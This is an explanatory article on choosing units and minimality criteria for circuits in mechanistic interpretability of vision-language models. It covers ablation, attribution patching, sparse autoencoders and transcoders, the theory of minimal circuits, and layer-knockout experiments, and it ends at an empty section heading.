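# Choosing the minimal circuit components for explaining vision-language model behaviour

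## What a circuit is and which parts of a vision-language model can belong to one

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and, in its most familiar form, produces text. Given a photograph of a fruit bowl and the question "How many bananas are there?", it should produce "3" if the bowl holds three. The model performs billions of multiplications and additions to get from the picture to the answer, and only some of them affect the count. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which operations inside a network produce a given behaviour, and what those operations compute. The standard explanation they propose for a behaviour is a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components, sometimes together with the connections between them.

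Researchers can divide a model into a few dozen layers, several hundred attention heads or hundreds of thousands of neurons, and each division leads to a different kind of circuit. The unit is the kind of part they build the circuit from. A component is one particular part, such as head 7 of layer 15. Granularity is how finely the unit divides the model.

Researchers also want circuits to be small, since the whole model reproduces its own behaviour perfectly but explains nothing. Smallness is often part of the definition. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a minimal subset of interconnected components that performs the computations a task needs. *Counting Circuits* (2026), a study of how large VLMs count, likewise seeks the minimal set of attention heads that drives a behaviour. But a set that is minimal when counted in heads may be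 enormous when counted in neurons, and researchers disagree about which count should matter.

### From photograph to answer

Nikankin and colleagues studied three VLMs (Qwen2-7B-VL-Instruct, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B-it) with what they call an adapter architecture, which is an image encoder followed by an adapter and then a language decoder.

The image encoder is typically a vision transformer. *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Sonia Joseph, 2024) describes how this network works in image classifiers. It cuts the picture into non-overlapping patches, flattens each patch into a list of numbers, linearly projects the list to a vector and adds a code for the patch's position. The patch vectors then pass through a stack of transformer blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between patches, and a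 multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each patch's vector separately. After a few blocks, the vector for a patch that shows only yellow banana skin can carry information about the whole banana.

The adapter projects these vectors into the space that the decoder, a language model, uses for words. The projected vectors are the image tokens, often hundreds per picture. The decoder receives them in one sequence with the question's tokens and runs the sequence through its own stack of transformer blocks. From the vector at the last position, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If "3" has the highest logit, the answer is "3".

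In a standard vision transformer, every patch can attend to every other patch, but tokens in a language decoder cannot attend to later ones. If the image comes before the question, the image tokens therefore have the same vectors whether the question is about bananas or the colour of the bowl, and any question-specific computation has to happen at later positions. Nikankin and colleagues accordingly divide the sequence into data positions (the image), query positions (the question) and the generation position (the last token, where the answer appears).

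### The residual stream

At each position, the vector that runs through the blocks is a sum. Interpretability researchers call it the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the original token embedding plus the output of every layer so far. One block changes the stream x in two steps:

x_mid = x + (sum of the outputs of the attention heads)

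x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Every component reads from the residual stream through a linear projection and adds its output back to the stream, which does no computation of its own. Attention heads move information between positions, so a head might read from an image token and add the result to the last position. MLP blocks work on one position at a time.

Because component outputs are added together, a researcher can replace one component's contribution and then run the rest of the model. An output also stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it, so a head in layer 20 can directly read what a head in layer 3 wrote. Elhage and colleagues express the strength of such a link as a "virtual weight", the product of the earlier component's output weights and the later component's input weights. They analysed small text-only transformers without MLP blocks, but the transformer decoders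 inside VLMs share the additive structure.

### The candidate units

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, survey the units that researchers have used, mostly in text-only models, and order them from coarse to fine. With edges added, the main candidates in a VLM are these:

| Unit | What one component is | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Everything one block computes | A few dozen in all, so even slow tests are affordable | Contains many computations at once |
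| MLP block | The feed-forward half of one block | As few as the layers, and separate from attention | Still opaque inside |
| Attention head | One of the parallel operations in an attention layer | Easy to list; shows movement of information between tokens | Usually has several roles |
| MLP neuron | One coordinate of an MLP block's hidden layer | A single number, already present in the model | Often responds to unrelated things |
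| Edge | The link by which one component's output reaches another's input | Shows the route as well as the parts | Very numerous |
| Learned feature | A direction in activation space found by a separately trained dictionary | Often has a recognisable meaning | Very numerous, and only approximates the model |

Two papers that both report "neuron circuits" may be describing different objects, because the term "neuron" has more than one definition. In the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, each gated MLP block multiplies its input by two weight matrices, passes one of the results through a non-linear function and multiplies the two together entry by entry. The n-th entry of the product is the activation of neuron n. The model then multiplies that number by the n-th row of an output matrix and adds the resulting vector to the residual stream. Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" more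 loosely, for any coordinate of any activation vector, including the residual stream. Coordinates of the residual stream are a poor candidate for a unit, because one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour.

The number of possible edges grows quickly with the number of components. *Counting Circuits* reports on a VLM with 784 attention heads, which form about 300,000 possible pairs even without counting MLP blocks.

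Researchers can also tie any of these units to one token position, so that "head 7 of layer 15 at the last token" and "head 7 of layer 15 at image token 40" are two components. Nikankin and colleagues do this for heads and MLP neurons. It makes the explanation more exact, since a head may matter only at the last position, but it also greatly increases the number of components. With 300 image tokens, the 784 heads become about 235,000 components at the image positions alone. The increase is larger for VLMs than for text-only models, whose test sentences often have fewer than twenty tokens.

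### How researchers measure a component's effect

Researchers can seldom tell whether a component matters by inspecting it, so they intervene on it. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which they replace the component's activation with something that lacks the relevant information and measure how the output changes. The usual measure is the logit difference, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. If the logit of "3" exceeds that of "5" by 4.0 in a normal run but by only 1.5 after researchers ablate one head, that head accounted for a good part of the model's preference for "3".

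Later components may depend on the average size of an activation, so replacing it with zero can disrupt them beyond the effect of removing the information it carries. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results, and used averages over a reference set of sentences instead. Replacing an activation with its average removes the information that varies between inputs and keeps what is constant. In the banana task, an average over many fruit photographs would remove the number but keep the information that the task is counting.

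A third possibility is the component's activation on a counterfactual input, an altered image or prompt with a different correct answer. For the photograph of three bananas, the counterfactual might be a photograph of five, with the same question. Activation patching means copying an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Joseph gives an example from an image-only classifier shown a picture of a cat and a dog. Patching a single head (head 4 of layer 11), at the one position from which the classifier takes its answer, flipped the prediction from "tabby cat" to "Border collie". This kind of patching tests only for information that differs between the two inputs, so the choice of counterfactual image can change the circuit.

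An exact test needs one run of the model for each component. That is affordable for 784 heads and hopeless for millions of neuron-position pairs, so most fine-grained work relies on attribution scores, which are estimates from gradients. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give the basic formula, known as attribution patching:

estimated effect = (gradient of the logit difference with respect to the activation) × (counterfactual activation − original activation)

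Suppose a component's activation is 2.0 on the original image and 0.5 on the counterfactual, and the gradient is 0.4. Patching the component should then change the logit difference by about 0.4 × (0.5 − 2.0) = −0.6. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate this effect for every component at once.

The formula assumes that the model's output changes linearly between the two activations, which it does not. In a small text-only model, Marks and colleagues found the estimates accurate for most components but too low in the earliest layers. The common remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the two inputs; Nikankin and colleagues use five. Because the score is still only an estimate of what an intervention would do, researchers rank components by attribution, keep the top few per cent and test the resulting circuit by ablating everything else.

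### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The criteria for that test come from Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small, a text-only model with 144 attention heads. The task was indirect object identification: after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads, which made up 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. They judged the circuit by whether it performs the task as well as the whole model (faithfulness), contains everything the model uses for the task (completeness) and has no irrelevant parts (minimality).

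They measured faithfulness as a gap. The full model had an average logit difference of 3.56, and the circuit, with all other heads replaced by averages, fell short of that by 0.46. It thus reached 87% of the model's performance. Later work mostly uses a normalised ratio, which also takes account of the score the model gets when researchers ablate everything:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

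Suppose that in a banana-counting task, the logit difference between "3" and "5" is 4.0 for the full model, −1.0 with every component ablated, and 3.2 with only the circuit left intact. Faithfulness is then (3.2 + 1.0) / (4.0 + 1.0) = 4.2 / 5.0 = 0.84. The fully ablated model can have a negative difference if the replacement activations come from a photograph of five bananas, because they push its output towards "5". Dividing the circuit's difference by the full model's, without the ablated baseline, would give 3.2 / 4.0 = 0.80 for the same circuit. A smaller discrepancy comes from the order of averaging, since Marks and colleagues average the logit differences over all examples before taking the ratio, while Nikankin and colleagues take a ratio for each prompt and average those.

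A faithful circuit can still omit components that the model can use for the task. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that copy the name to the output, performance dropped by only 5%, because backup heads that normally do little of this copying took over. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. A circuit that includes only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete.

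Their completeness test requires that, for every subset K of the circuit, removing K from both the circuit and the full model leaves the two with similar performance. The best-known circuit in the field is incomplete by the strictest version of this test. It has 26 heads, and so some 67 million subsets, of which they tested only a sample. Random subsets and subsets containing all heads of one type revealed few problems, but a search for bad cases found subsets where the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score.

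Many researchers now use a test that needs less computation. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that, because sampled subsets gave unreliable results, later studies ablate the circuit itself and measure how much of the task the rest of the model can still do. The ideal normalised score is 0. If ablating the banana circuit leaves a logit difference of −0.5, the score is (−0.5 + 1.0) / 5.0 = 0.1, meaning a tenth of the performance survives without the circuit. This is the older test with K set to the entire circuit. It catches a duplicate sub-circuit that the researchers missed entirely, but a circuit can pass it and still fail on the smaller subsets where Wang and colleagues found their worst results.

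The 2022 definition of minimality requires that, for each head in the circuit, there is some set of other heads whose removal makes the loss of that head noticeable. All 26 heads passed, though for some the effect was as small as 1% of the original logit difference. A circuit can pass this test even if a smaller one would do, and the test is only one of several non-equivalent forms of minimality. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the criteria, also had a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right answer's score. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. They still preferred the larger circuit as an explanation because the smaller one was easier to prove incomplete.

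### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

Neurons are the finest parts that the model itself supplies, and each is a single number. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to build small circuits with clear parts from them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, pieces of programming code and personal names. A reader learns very little from seeing such a neuron in a circuit diagram.

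The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed in small artificial networks. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent three features, "banana", "bicycle" and "staircase", with directions 120 degrees apart. If "banana" points in the positive direction along the first neuron's axis, "bicycle" and "staircase" both point partly in the negative direction, so the first neuron's activation changes with all three.

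The scheme works as long as the features rarely occur together. When only "banana" is present, at strength 1, the reading is 1 along the banana direction and −0.5 along the other two, and a threshold at zero removes the false signals. When "banana" and "bicycle" are both present at that strength, their readings both drop to 0.5. Superposition depends on sparsity, meaning few features are active on any one input, and on some tolerance for interference, so rare features are the most likely to share dimensions.

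It is unclear how far this describes large models. *Toy Models of Superposition* presents the basic phenomenon as likely to carry over to real networks, but is much less certain about the detailed geometry. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The observation behind it is better established, namely that directions researchers find by other means often have a clearer meaning than single neurons do.

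### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, small network that looks for such directions. Researchers freeze the model, collect its activations on a large body of data and train the SAE to rebuild each activation vector x from a few entries in a large dictionary:

x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + error

Here b is a constant vector, each v is a dictionary direction (a feature) and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the active features, so nearly all the f's are zero for any given input. In the best case, a VLM's vector for an image patch showing part of a banana becomes a short list of features, such as "yellow", "curved edge" and "fruit", which is easier to interpret than the activations of individual neurons.

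The error term remains even with large dictionaries. In the small text-only model that Marks and colleagues studied, it accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance, with dictionaries 64 times as large as the vectors they described. They keep the error term in the circuit as a separate component, which accounts for its effect, but that component has no interpretation. A circuit that relies heavily on error terms therefore leaves part of the behaviour unexplained.

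SAEs describe what an activation contains, but not how the next MLP block transforms it. An SAE feature is usually a mixture of many neurons, each with its own non-linearity, so tracing one feature through an MLP block to another can involve nearly the whole block. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) addresses this with transcoders. An SAE learns to reproduce its own input, whereas a transcoder takes the MLP block's input and learns to reproduce the block's output. Both use a few active features out of many.

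This makes the links between features much simpler. An earlier transcoder feature's direct contribution to a later one is its activation on the current input multiplied by a fixed number that depends only on the trained weights. For example, Dunefsky and colleagues describe a feature that fires on Polish surnames. Patching can show that this feature drives a later one on a particular sentence, whereas the fixed number measures how strongly the two connect on any sentence, to the extent that the transcoder is a good copy of the MLP block. In a blind comparison on a text-only model, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from an SAE, so the simpler links did not make the features harder to interpret.

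Transcoders have other drawbacks. Training one involves a setting that trades sparsity against accuracy, since having fewer active features makes the circuit easier to read but copies the MLP block less accurately. The dictionaries are also very large. Those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of text-only models, have 163,840 features per layer, which would give almost five million candidates in a 30-layer model. Transcoders also may not always find something the neurons lacked. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are essentially the same as neurons.

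### The open question

Choosing a unit therefore means trading a short list of parts against parts that are easy to interpret. Coarse units give short lists, but each part does many things. For example, the claim that "layers 14 to 20 matter for counting" is easy to test but explains little about how the counting works. Finer units are easier to interpret, but the lists are longer and can become too long to read or to test by direct intervention. Learned features are the easiest to interpret, but they add approximation error, so the circuit partly describes the learned dictionary rather than the model. For robot-control models built on VLMs, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports that intervening directly on features becomes prohibitive because there are so many of them.

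Mueller and colleagues conclude that the right unit depends on the purpose. Layers or heads may be enough for finding where in a model something happens. To explain how it happens, they recommend starting from fine-grained learned directions if computing power allows. This advice is sensible, but it does not settle which unit better explains a particular behaviour, and in 2024 they noted that direct comparisons between units were still rare. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods that covers only language models, leaves the joint problem of choosing units and building circuits from them to future work.

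Joseph (2024) wrote in *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability* that, for models that handle images, it was "still unclear if neurons or SAE features are the best unit of representation". Joseph cautioned that neurons may only seem to represent the things that activate them most, and that the same could be true of SAE features. An SAE feature that activates on pictures of pies may have no influence on whether the model classifies a picture as a pie, and researchers can only find out by intervening on the feature. Joseph also questioned whether neurons that seem to represent several features really hold them in superposition. Researchers often look only at the images that activate a neuron most strongly, and on that evidence a neuron that signals different things at different strengths could look much like one that holds several features in superposition.

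## What theory says about minimal circuits

Every head in Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit passed their minimality test, yet a smaller circuit came closer to the full model's score. This is possible because "minimal" has several meanings. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) distinguish four and prove which search procedures can find circuits that meet each definition. The definitions apply to any neural network and any unit, but their experiments used small image models and text-only language models, not VLMs.

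### Four forms of minimality

All four forms assume a faithfulness test that any proposed circuit either passes or fails. For instance, researchers might accept a circuit if its logit difference is within 0.5 of the full model's. A component is a breaking point if the circuit passes the test with it and fails without it.

| Form | What it requires of a circuit that passes the test |
|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is a breaking point |
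| Locally minimal | Every component is a breaking point |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components, of whatever size, makes the circuit fail |
| Cardinally minimal | No passing circuit anywhere in the model has fewer components |

Hadad, Katz and Bassan illustrate the differences with a toy network that has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. Six nodes feed into an XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1:

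v1 = x2

v2 = v3 = x1

v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2

v6 = x2 XOR x2 = 0

Two identical inputs to an XOR cancel out, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, v6 contributes nothing, and the whole network outputs x2. A circuit passes the test if, with the other nodes left out, it also outputs x2 for every combination of inputs.

The circuit {v1, v2, v3} passes, since x2 XOR x1 XOR x1 = x2. Removing either v2 or v3 makes it output x1 XOR x2, which is wrong whenever x1 is 1, and removing v1 makes it always output 0. All three nodes therefore seem indispensable when removed one at a time, but v1 alone is enough because v2 and v3 cancel each other. The circuit is locally minimal but not subset-minimal.

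The circuit {v2, v4} also passes, because x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2) = x2. Neither node is enough alone, so the circuit is subset-minimal, but it is twice the size of {v1}, the only cardinally minimal circuit. Pruning {v2, v4} cannot produce {v1}, because {v2, v4} does not contain v1.

The network has 64 subsets of nodes, and 16 of them pass. All 16 are quasi-minimal, eight are locally minimal, five are subset-minimal and one is cardinally minimal. Hadad and colleagues give {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but removing any one of its nodes changes the output, so it is also locally minimal. The full six-node network is a better example, because removing v6 doesn't change the output.

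### Searching by removal

Many circuit-discovery methods rest on a greedy algorithm:

1. Start with the whole model as the circuit, and put its components in a fixed order, usually from the output back to the input.
2. Run the faithfulness test on the circuit without the next component.
3. If the circuit passes, delete that component for good. Otherwise keep it.
4. Stop when every component has had its turn.

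The final circuit always passes the test, but the guarantee of minimality is weak. When a deletion first fails, the current circuit has a breaking point and so is quasi-minimal. Later deletions can change which components matter, so the final circuit may not be quasi-minimal. Repeating the pass until no more components can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit but requires many more tests.

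Binary search takes much less computation. It deletes the first half of the ordered list, then tries deleting a longer stretch if the circuit passes and a shorter one if it fails. It ends when deleting one more component, the breaking point, would make the circuit fail. It doesn't show whether the circuit needs its other components.

| Procedure | Number of tests | For 784 attention heads | Guarantee |
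|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Order log n | 10 | Final circuit is quasi-minimal |
| One greedy pass | n | 784 | Search visits a quasi-minimal circuit |
| Repeated greedy passes | Order n² | Up to 307,720 | Final circuit is locally minimal |

On the XOR network, greedy removal deletes only v6, whatever order it tries the nodes in, and further passes remove nothing more. It returns five nodes, although one would be enough.

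Hadad and colleagues prove that infinitely many networks have the same problem. In one of them, two nodes compute the same function of the input x, and the output subtracts one from the other and adds x. Removing both nodes leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. Trained models also contain components that work against each other, such as the attention heads in GPT-2 small that lower the correct answer's score.

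If researchers rank components by attribution score and keep the shortest top-ranked list that passes, the last component on the list is a breaking point, meaning the circuit fails without it. The circuit is therefore quasi-minimal, but it isn't guaranteed to meet any stronger standard of minimality.

### Monotonicity and blocking sets

Greedy removal gets stuck because adding a component to a circuit that passes the faithfulness test can make it fail. In the XOR network, for example, {v1} passes but {v1, v2} fails. A faithfulness test is monotonic if every circuit that contains a passing circuit also passes.

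With a monotonic test, a single greedy pass yields a subset-minimal circuit. If the final circuit contained a smaller one that passes, it would also contain some component that is not in the smaller one. When the algorithm tried deleting that component, the remaining components would have included the whole smaller circuit, so by monotonicity they would have passed. The algorithm would then have deleted the component, so it could not be in the final circuit.

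Ordinary tests are often not monotonic, so adding components to a circuit that passes can make it fail. With a tolerance of 0.2, for example, Wang and colleagues' smaller circuit would pass, but their 26-head circuit, which adds heads to it, would fail.

Hadad and colleagues construct a test that is monotonic under certain conditions. To pass, a circuit must match the model, within a tolerance, for every input in a continuous region and every set of replacement activations that inputs from that region, or a larger one, can produce. A component that joins the circuit takes its true activation, which the test already allowed as a replacement, so enlarging the circuit adds no new cases to check. The proof assumes that any activations possible in one part of the network can occur with any possible in another. This is a strong assumption because a single input determines all of the network's activations.

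A monotonic test also makes it possible to search for the smallest circuit directly. Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets, which here are groups of components whose removal from the full model makes it fail. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. The smallest set that does so, called a minimum hitting set, is a cardinally minimal circuit.

Suppose a model has heads a, b, c and d, and fails if it loses a, or if it loses both b and c. The minimal blocking sets are {a} and {b, c}, so the smallest circuits are {a, b} and {a, c}. This happens in practice when attention heads back each other up, which leaves two equally small circuits.

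The search tests single components, then pairs, then larger groups, and collects the blocking sets. A solver then finds the minimum hitting set, which is the smallest set of components that includes at least one from each blocking set collected, and the researchers test whether it is faithful. If it is, no smaller circuit exists; if not, its size is still a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. The method is practical only when small blocking sets are informative enough, since a model with 784 heads has about 80 million groups of three.

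### Certified circuits in image models

Hadad and colleagues tested these ideas on four small image models: a digit classifier, a traffic-sign classifier, a classifier of everyday objects and animals, and a network that uses runway images to guide a taxiing aircraft. The units were neurons in the digit classifier and, in the other three models, convolutional filters, which are pattern detectors that slide across the image.

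The sampling version of the greedy algorithm checked each deletion on a batch of three images. The certified version used a program that proves bounds on a network's output, and deleted a component only if the circuit provably stayed within tolerance for every small change to the pixels of those images. Both versions set the activations outside the circuit to zero.

| Model | Components | Sampling: average size | Sampling: circuits that proved robust | Sampling: time | Certified: average size | Certified: time |
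|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the certified circuits were robust, which follows from how the algorithm builds them. Most sampling-based circuits failed under pixel changes too small to see. Preventing this took only a few extra components, about three neurons on average in the digit classifier.

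A second experiment varied the replacement activations instead of the images. In the digit classifier, 58.0% of the circuits found with zero ablation stayed within tolerance when the replacements came from slightly altered copies of the image. The certified circuits were smaller here, averaging 17.0 neurons against 20.0. This test is lenient because activations from a nearly identical image still carry most of the information about the digit. In one run of a related experiment, the search deleted every component and the empty circuit passed. Strict tolerances can instead leave a circuit almost as large as the model, as with CIFAR-10, where the certified circuits kept about 66 of 72 filters.

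To compare the forms of minimality, Hadad and colleagues required circuits in the digit classifier to have both kinds of robustness at once. Binary search was fastest but found the largest circuits, greedy removal took longer and found smaller ones, and the blocking-set method was slowest. In some runs the greedy circuit was exactly as small as the lower bound, proving that no smaller circuit existed. This took thousands of proof attempts per image for a network of 34 neurons. Such proofs are still difficult for transformers, so a certified circuit in a full-sized VLM is a long way off.

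### Which searches are feasible

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, ask how hard such searches are in principle. They study multi-layer perceptrons with single neurons as the unit. Their results for circuits that only have to work on a given input, or on a fixed set of inputs, include these:

| Search | Difficulty |
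|---|---|
| A circuit of at most u neurons that reproduces the output on its own | NP-complete |
| The size of the smallest such circuit, even approximately | Intractable |
| The number of such circuits | #P-complete |
| At most u neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete |
| At most u neurons whose patching carries over another input's answer | NP-complete |
| At most u neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard |
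| A subset-minimal circuit of any size | Open |
| Whether a behaviour survives any ablation within a chosen set of neurons | Feasible if the set is small |
| A quasi-minimal circuit | Feasible |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Feasible |

No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in time that grows only polynomially with problem size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. #P-complete counting problems are at least as hard. Finding a small sufficient circuit remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit is tiny. If the circuit must match the model on every possible input, the problem falls into a class believed to be harder still. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap in difficulty partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set can fail on other inputs.

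They also use the results to explain the mixed record of ACDC, a widely used program that removes connections one at a time when removing them has little effect on the output. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These can contain many superfluous parts around a few essential ones, which would explain why ACDC's circuits are often larger than necessary and vary with its settings.

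These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think the evidence so far is against it. NP-complete problems also have good practical solvers, which is why the blocking-set method can work. Coarser units reduce the number of candidates. A model with 28 layers has about 268 million subsets of layers, which a computer could list, whereas 784 heads have about 10^236 subsets.

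### Several circuits for one behaviour

An exhaustive search might find more than one answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on toy models small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits met the usual criteria, and so did several interpretations, or accounts of what a circuit's parts compute. For example, a circuit for XOR might compute "at least one input is 1, but not both" or "the first is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse". Both produce the same outputs, so researchers cannot tell from the outputs which one the circuit computes.

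In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found multiple circuits in GPT-2, each a set of edges. They searched for one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. For indirect object identification, the task Wang and colleagues studied, the two searches produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each less than 4% of the total. The circuits shared only 96 edges, but each was 100% accurate with all other edges set to zero. Without either circuit, the rest of the model did no better than guessing.

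That last result complicates the claim that the circuits are independent. Deleting the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model still fails. Either the 96 edges they share are vital, or the remaining edges outside the second circuit interfere with it, in which case the test is not monotonic.

Other results from the same study suggest that the circuits share a common core. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, which averaged 929 edges each, but those 11 alone were over 90% accurate. Three of them, forming a path from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output, reached 86.7%. When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using these three edges, it found no circuit above 80% for the task as a whole, but it did find good circuits when they split the task by sentence template. They conclude that no component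 is essential. The same evidence could mean that which components are essential depends on how broadly researchers define the task.

Removing edges one at a time can also hide their importance. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. This is the opposite of the error in the XOR network, where single removals made unnecessary nodes look necessary.

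Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar pattern in five text-only models, using 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in the text. The circuits differed even between repeated runs under the same conditions. However, edges found under one condition generally helped under the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that discovery methods sample from a class of interchangeable circuits. As a check, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and their method detected that the mechanisms differed.

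Part of the variation comes from the search itself. When Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer, the resulting circuits averaged 353 edges but had 174 in common. They also argue mathematically that many solutions should be expected, because if each edge adds roughly independently to the answer's score, different sets of edges can reach nearly the same total. For example, edges contributing 1.2 and 0.9 have the same total as edges contributing 1.1 and 1.0, and the number of possible combinations grows very fast with the size of the model. This argument depends on contributions being additive, which is only approximately true of a real network.

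One response is to accept several explanations. If the purpose is to predict or control the model, any circuit that does so reliably is useful, and Chen and colleagues propose treating each as one valid realisation among many. Researchers who want to understand how the model works may require more than faithfulness. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the edges that most runs select and testing every circuit under every condition. Chang and Bergen recommend in *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) that a circuit be necessary as well as sufficient.

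Extra criteria can rule out many candidates, but sometimes more than one remains. In the XOR network, v2 and v3 compute the same function, so no test of behaviour could justify choosing {v2, v4} over {v3, v4}.

### What "the minimal circuit" can mean

Whether a circuit is minimal depends on the unit, the faithfulness test and the tolerance, and each choice can change the answer considerably. In Hadad and colleagues' digit classifier, the certified circuits averaged 22.0 neurons when the right answer's score had to stay within 0.5 of the model's, and 12.3 when it had to stay within 3.0. The output measure mattered even more. Circuits checked on sampled images needed about 5 of the 34 neurons to keep half of the top answer's lead over the runner-up, but about 26 to keep all ten scores within 4.0 of the model's.

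The meaning of a circuit's size depends on the unit it is counted in. Chang and Bergen used individual parameters as the unit when they isolated the parts of text-only models that predict the next token from the current one alone. In a model with a billion parameters, a subnetwork containing 0.17% of the non-embedding parameters was enough to track these predictions closely. That subnetwork still has more than a million parameters, far too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

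Anyone who reports that a VLM counts bananas with a "minimal circuit of 20 heads" therefore needs to specify which test the circuit passed, how closely it had to match the model, and which form of minimality the search could guarantee. Even if 20 is provably the smallest number of heads, a different set of 20 may pass the same test.

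## Experiments that switch off layers and attention heads

Layers are the coarsest unit, and there are few enough that researchers can intervene on each one directly. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* to trace how information gets from the image to the answer. They used attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen groups of tokens. For example, they could stop the question tokens from attending to the image tokens in a few layers and leave the rest of the model running.

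Attention knockout stops an attention head from passing information between two chosen positions. At each position, the head compares a query vector with key vectors from that position and every earlier one. The model converts the results into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors from those positions, each multiplied by its weight. Knockout sets the result of one comparison to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero.

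### Stages of image-to-text flow

Zhang and colleagues tested four models from LLaVA, a family of open VLMs, on six types of question about photographs, such as "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?" They kept only questions that the models answered correctly, about 920 of each type. They then blocked one connection at a time in windows of nine layers and recorded how far the probability of the right answer fell. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, they found this pattern:

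| Blocked connection | Where blocking matters most | Fall in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Image to question | Layers 0–4 | About 60% on average |
| Image to question | Around layer 10 | About 21% on average for four question types, less for the other two |
| Question to last position | Middle layers | Up to about 30% |
| Image to last position | Nowhere in particular | Negligible for most question types |

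To find out what information passes from the image to the question in each of the two stages, they separated the image patches showing objects mentioned in the question from the rest. Blocking the other patches caused most of the early fall, and blocking the relevant ones caused most of the fall around layer 10. They conclude that the question's tokens first receive general information about the image and then details of the relevant objects. The combined information then moves to the last position, where the answer can be read from about the middle of the network.

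This is a useful map, but each test blocks every head in nine neighbouring layers, so one "stage" could contain many separate computations. Blocking heads, like zero ablation, can also disrupt the model in general, which may account for part of the 60% fall.

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, studied PaliGemma-3B, a VLM whose decoder has 18 layers. They replaced the image tokens' vectors in layers 15–17 with those from layers 2–4. The output barely changed, with an average divergence from the normal output of 0.20, where 0 means no change, compared with 34.23 when they did the same with text tokens. They infer that image tokens need little processing in the decoder and that the model retrieves visual information late. However, the replacement would also have little effect if the model had already copied the relevant visual information to the text positions,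 as Zhang and colleagues' results suggest for LLaVA.

### Switching off one head at a time

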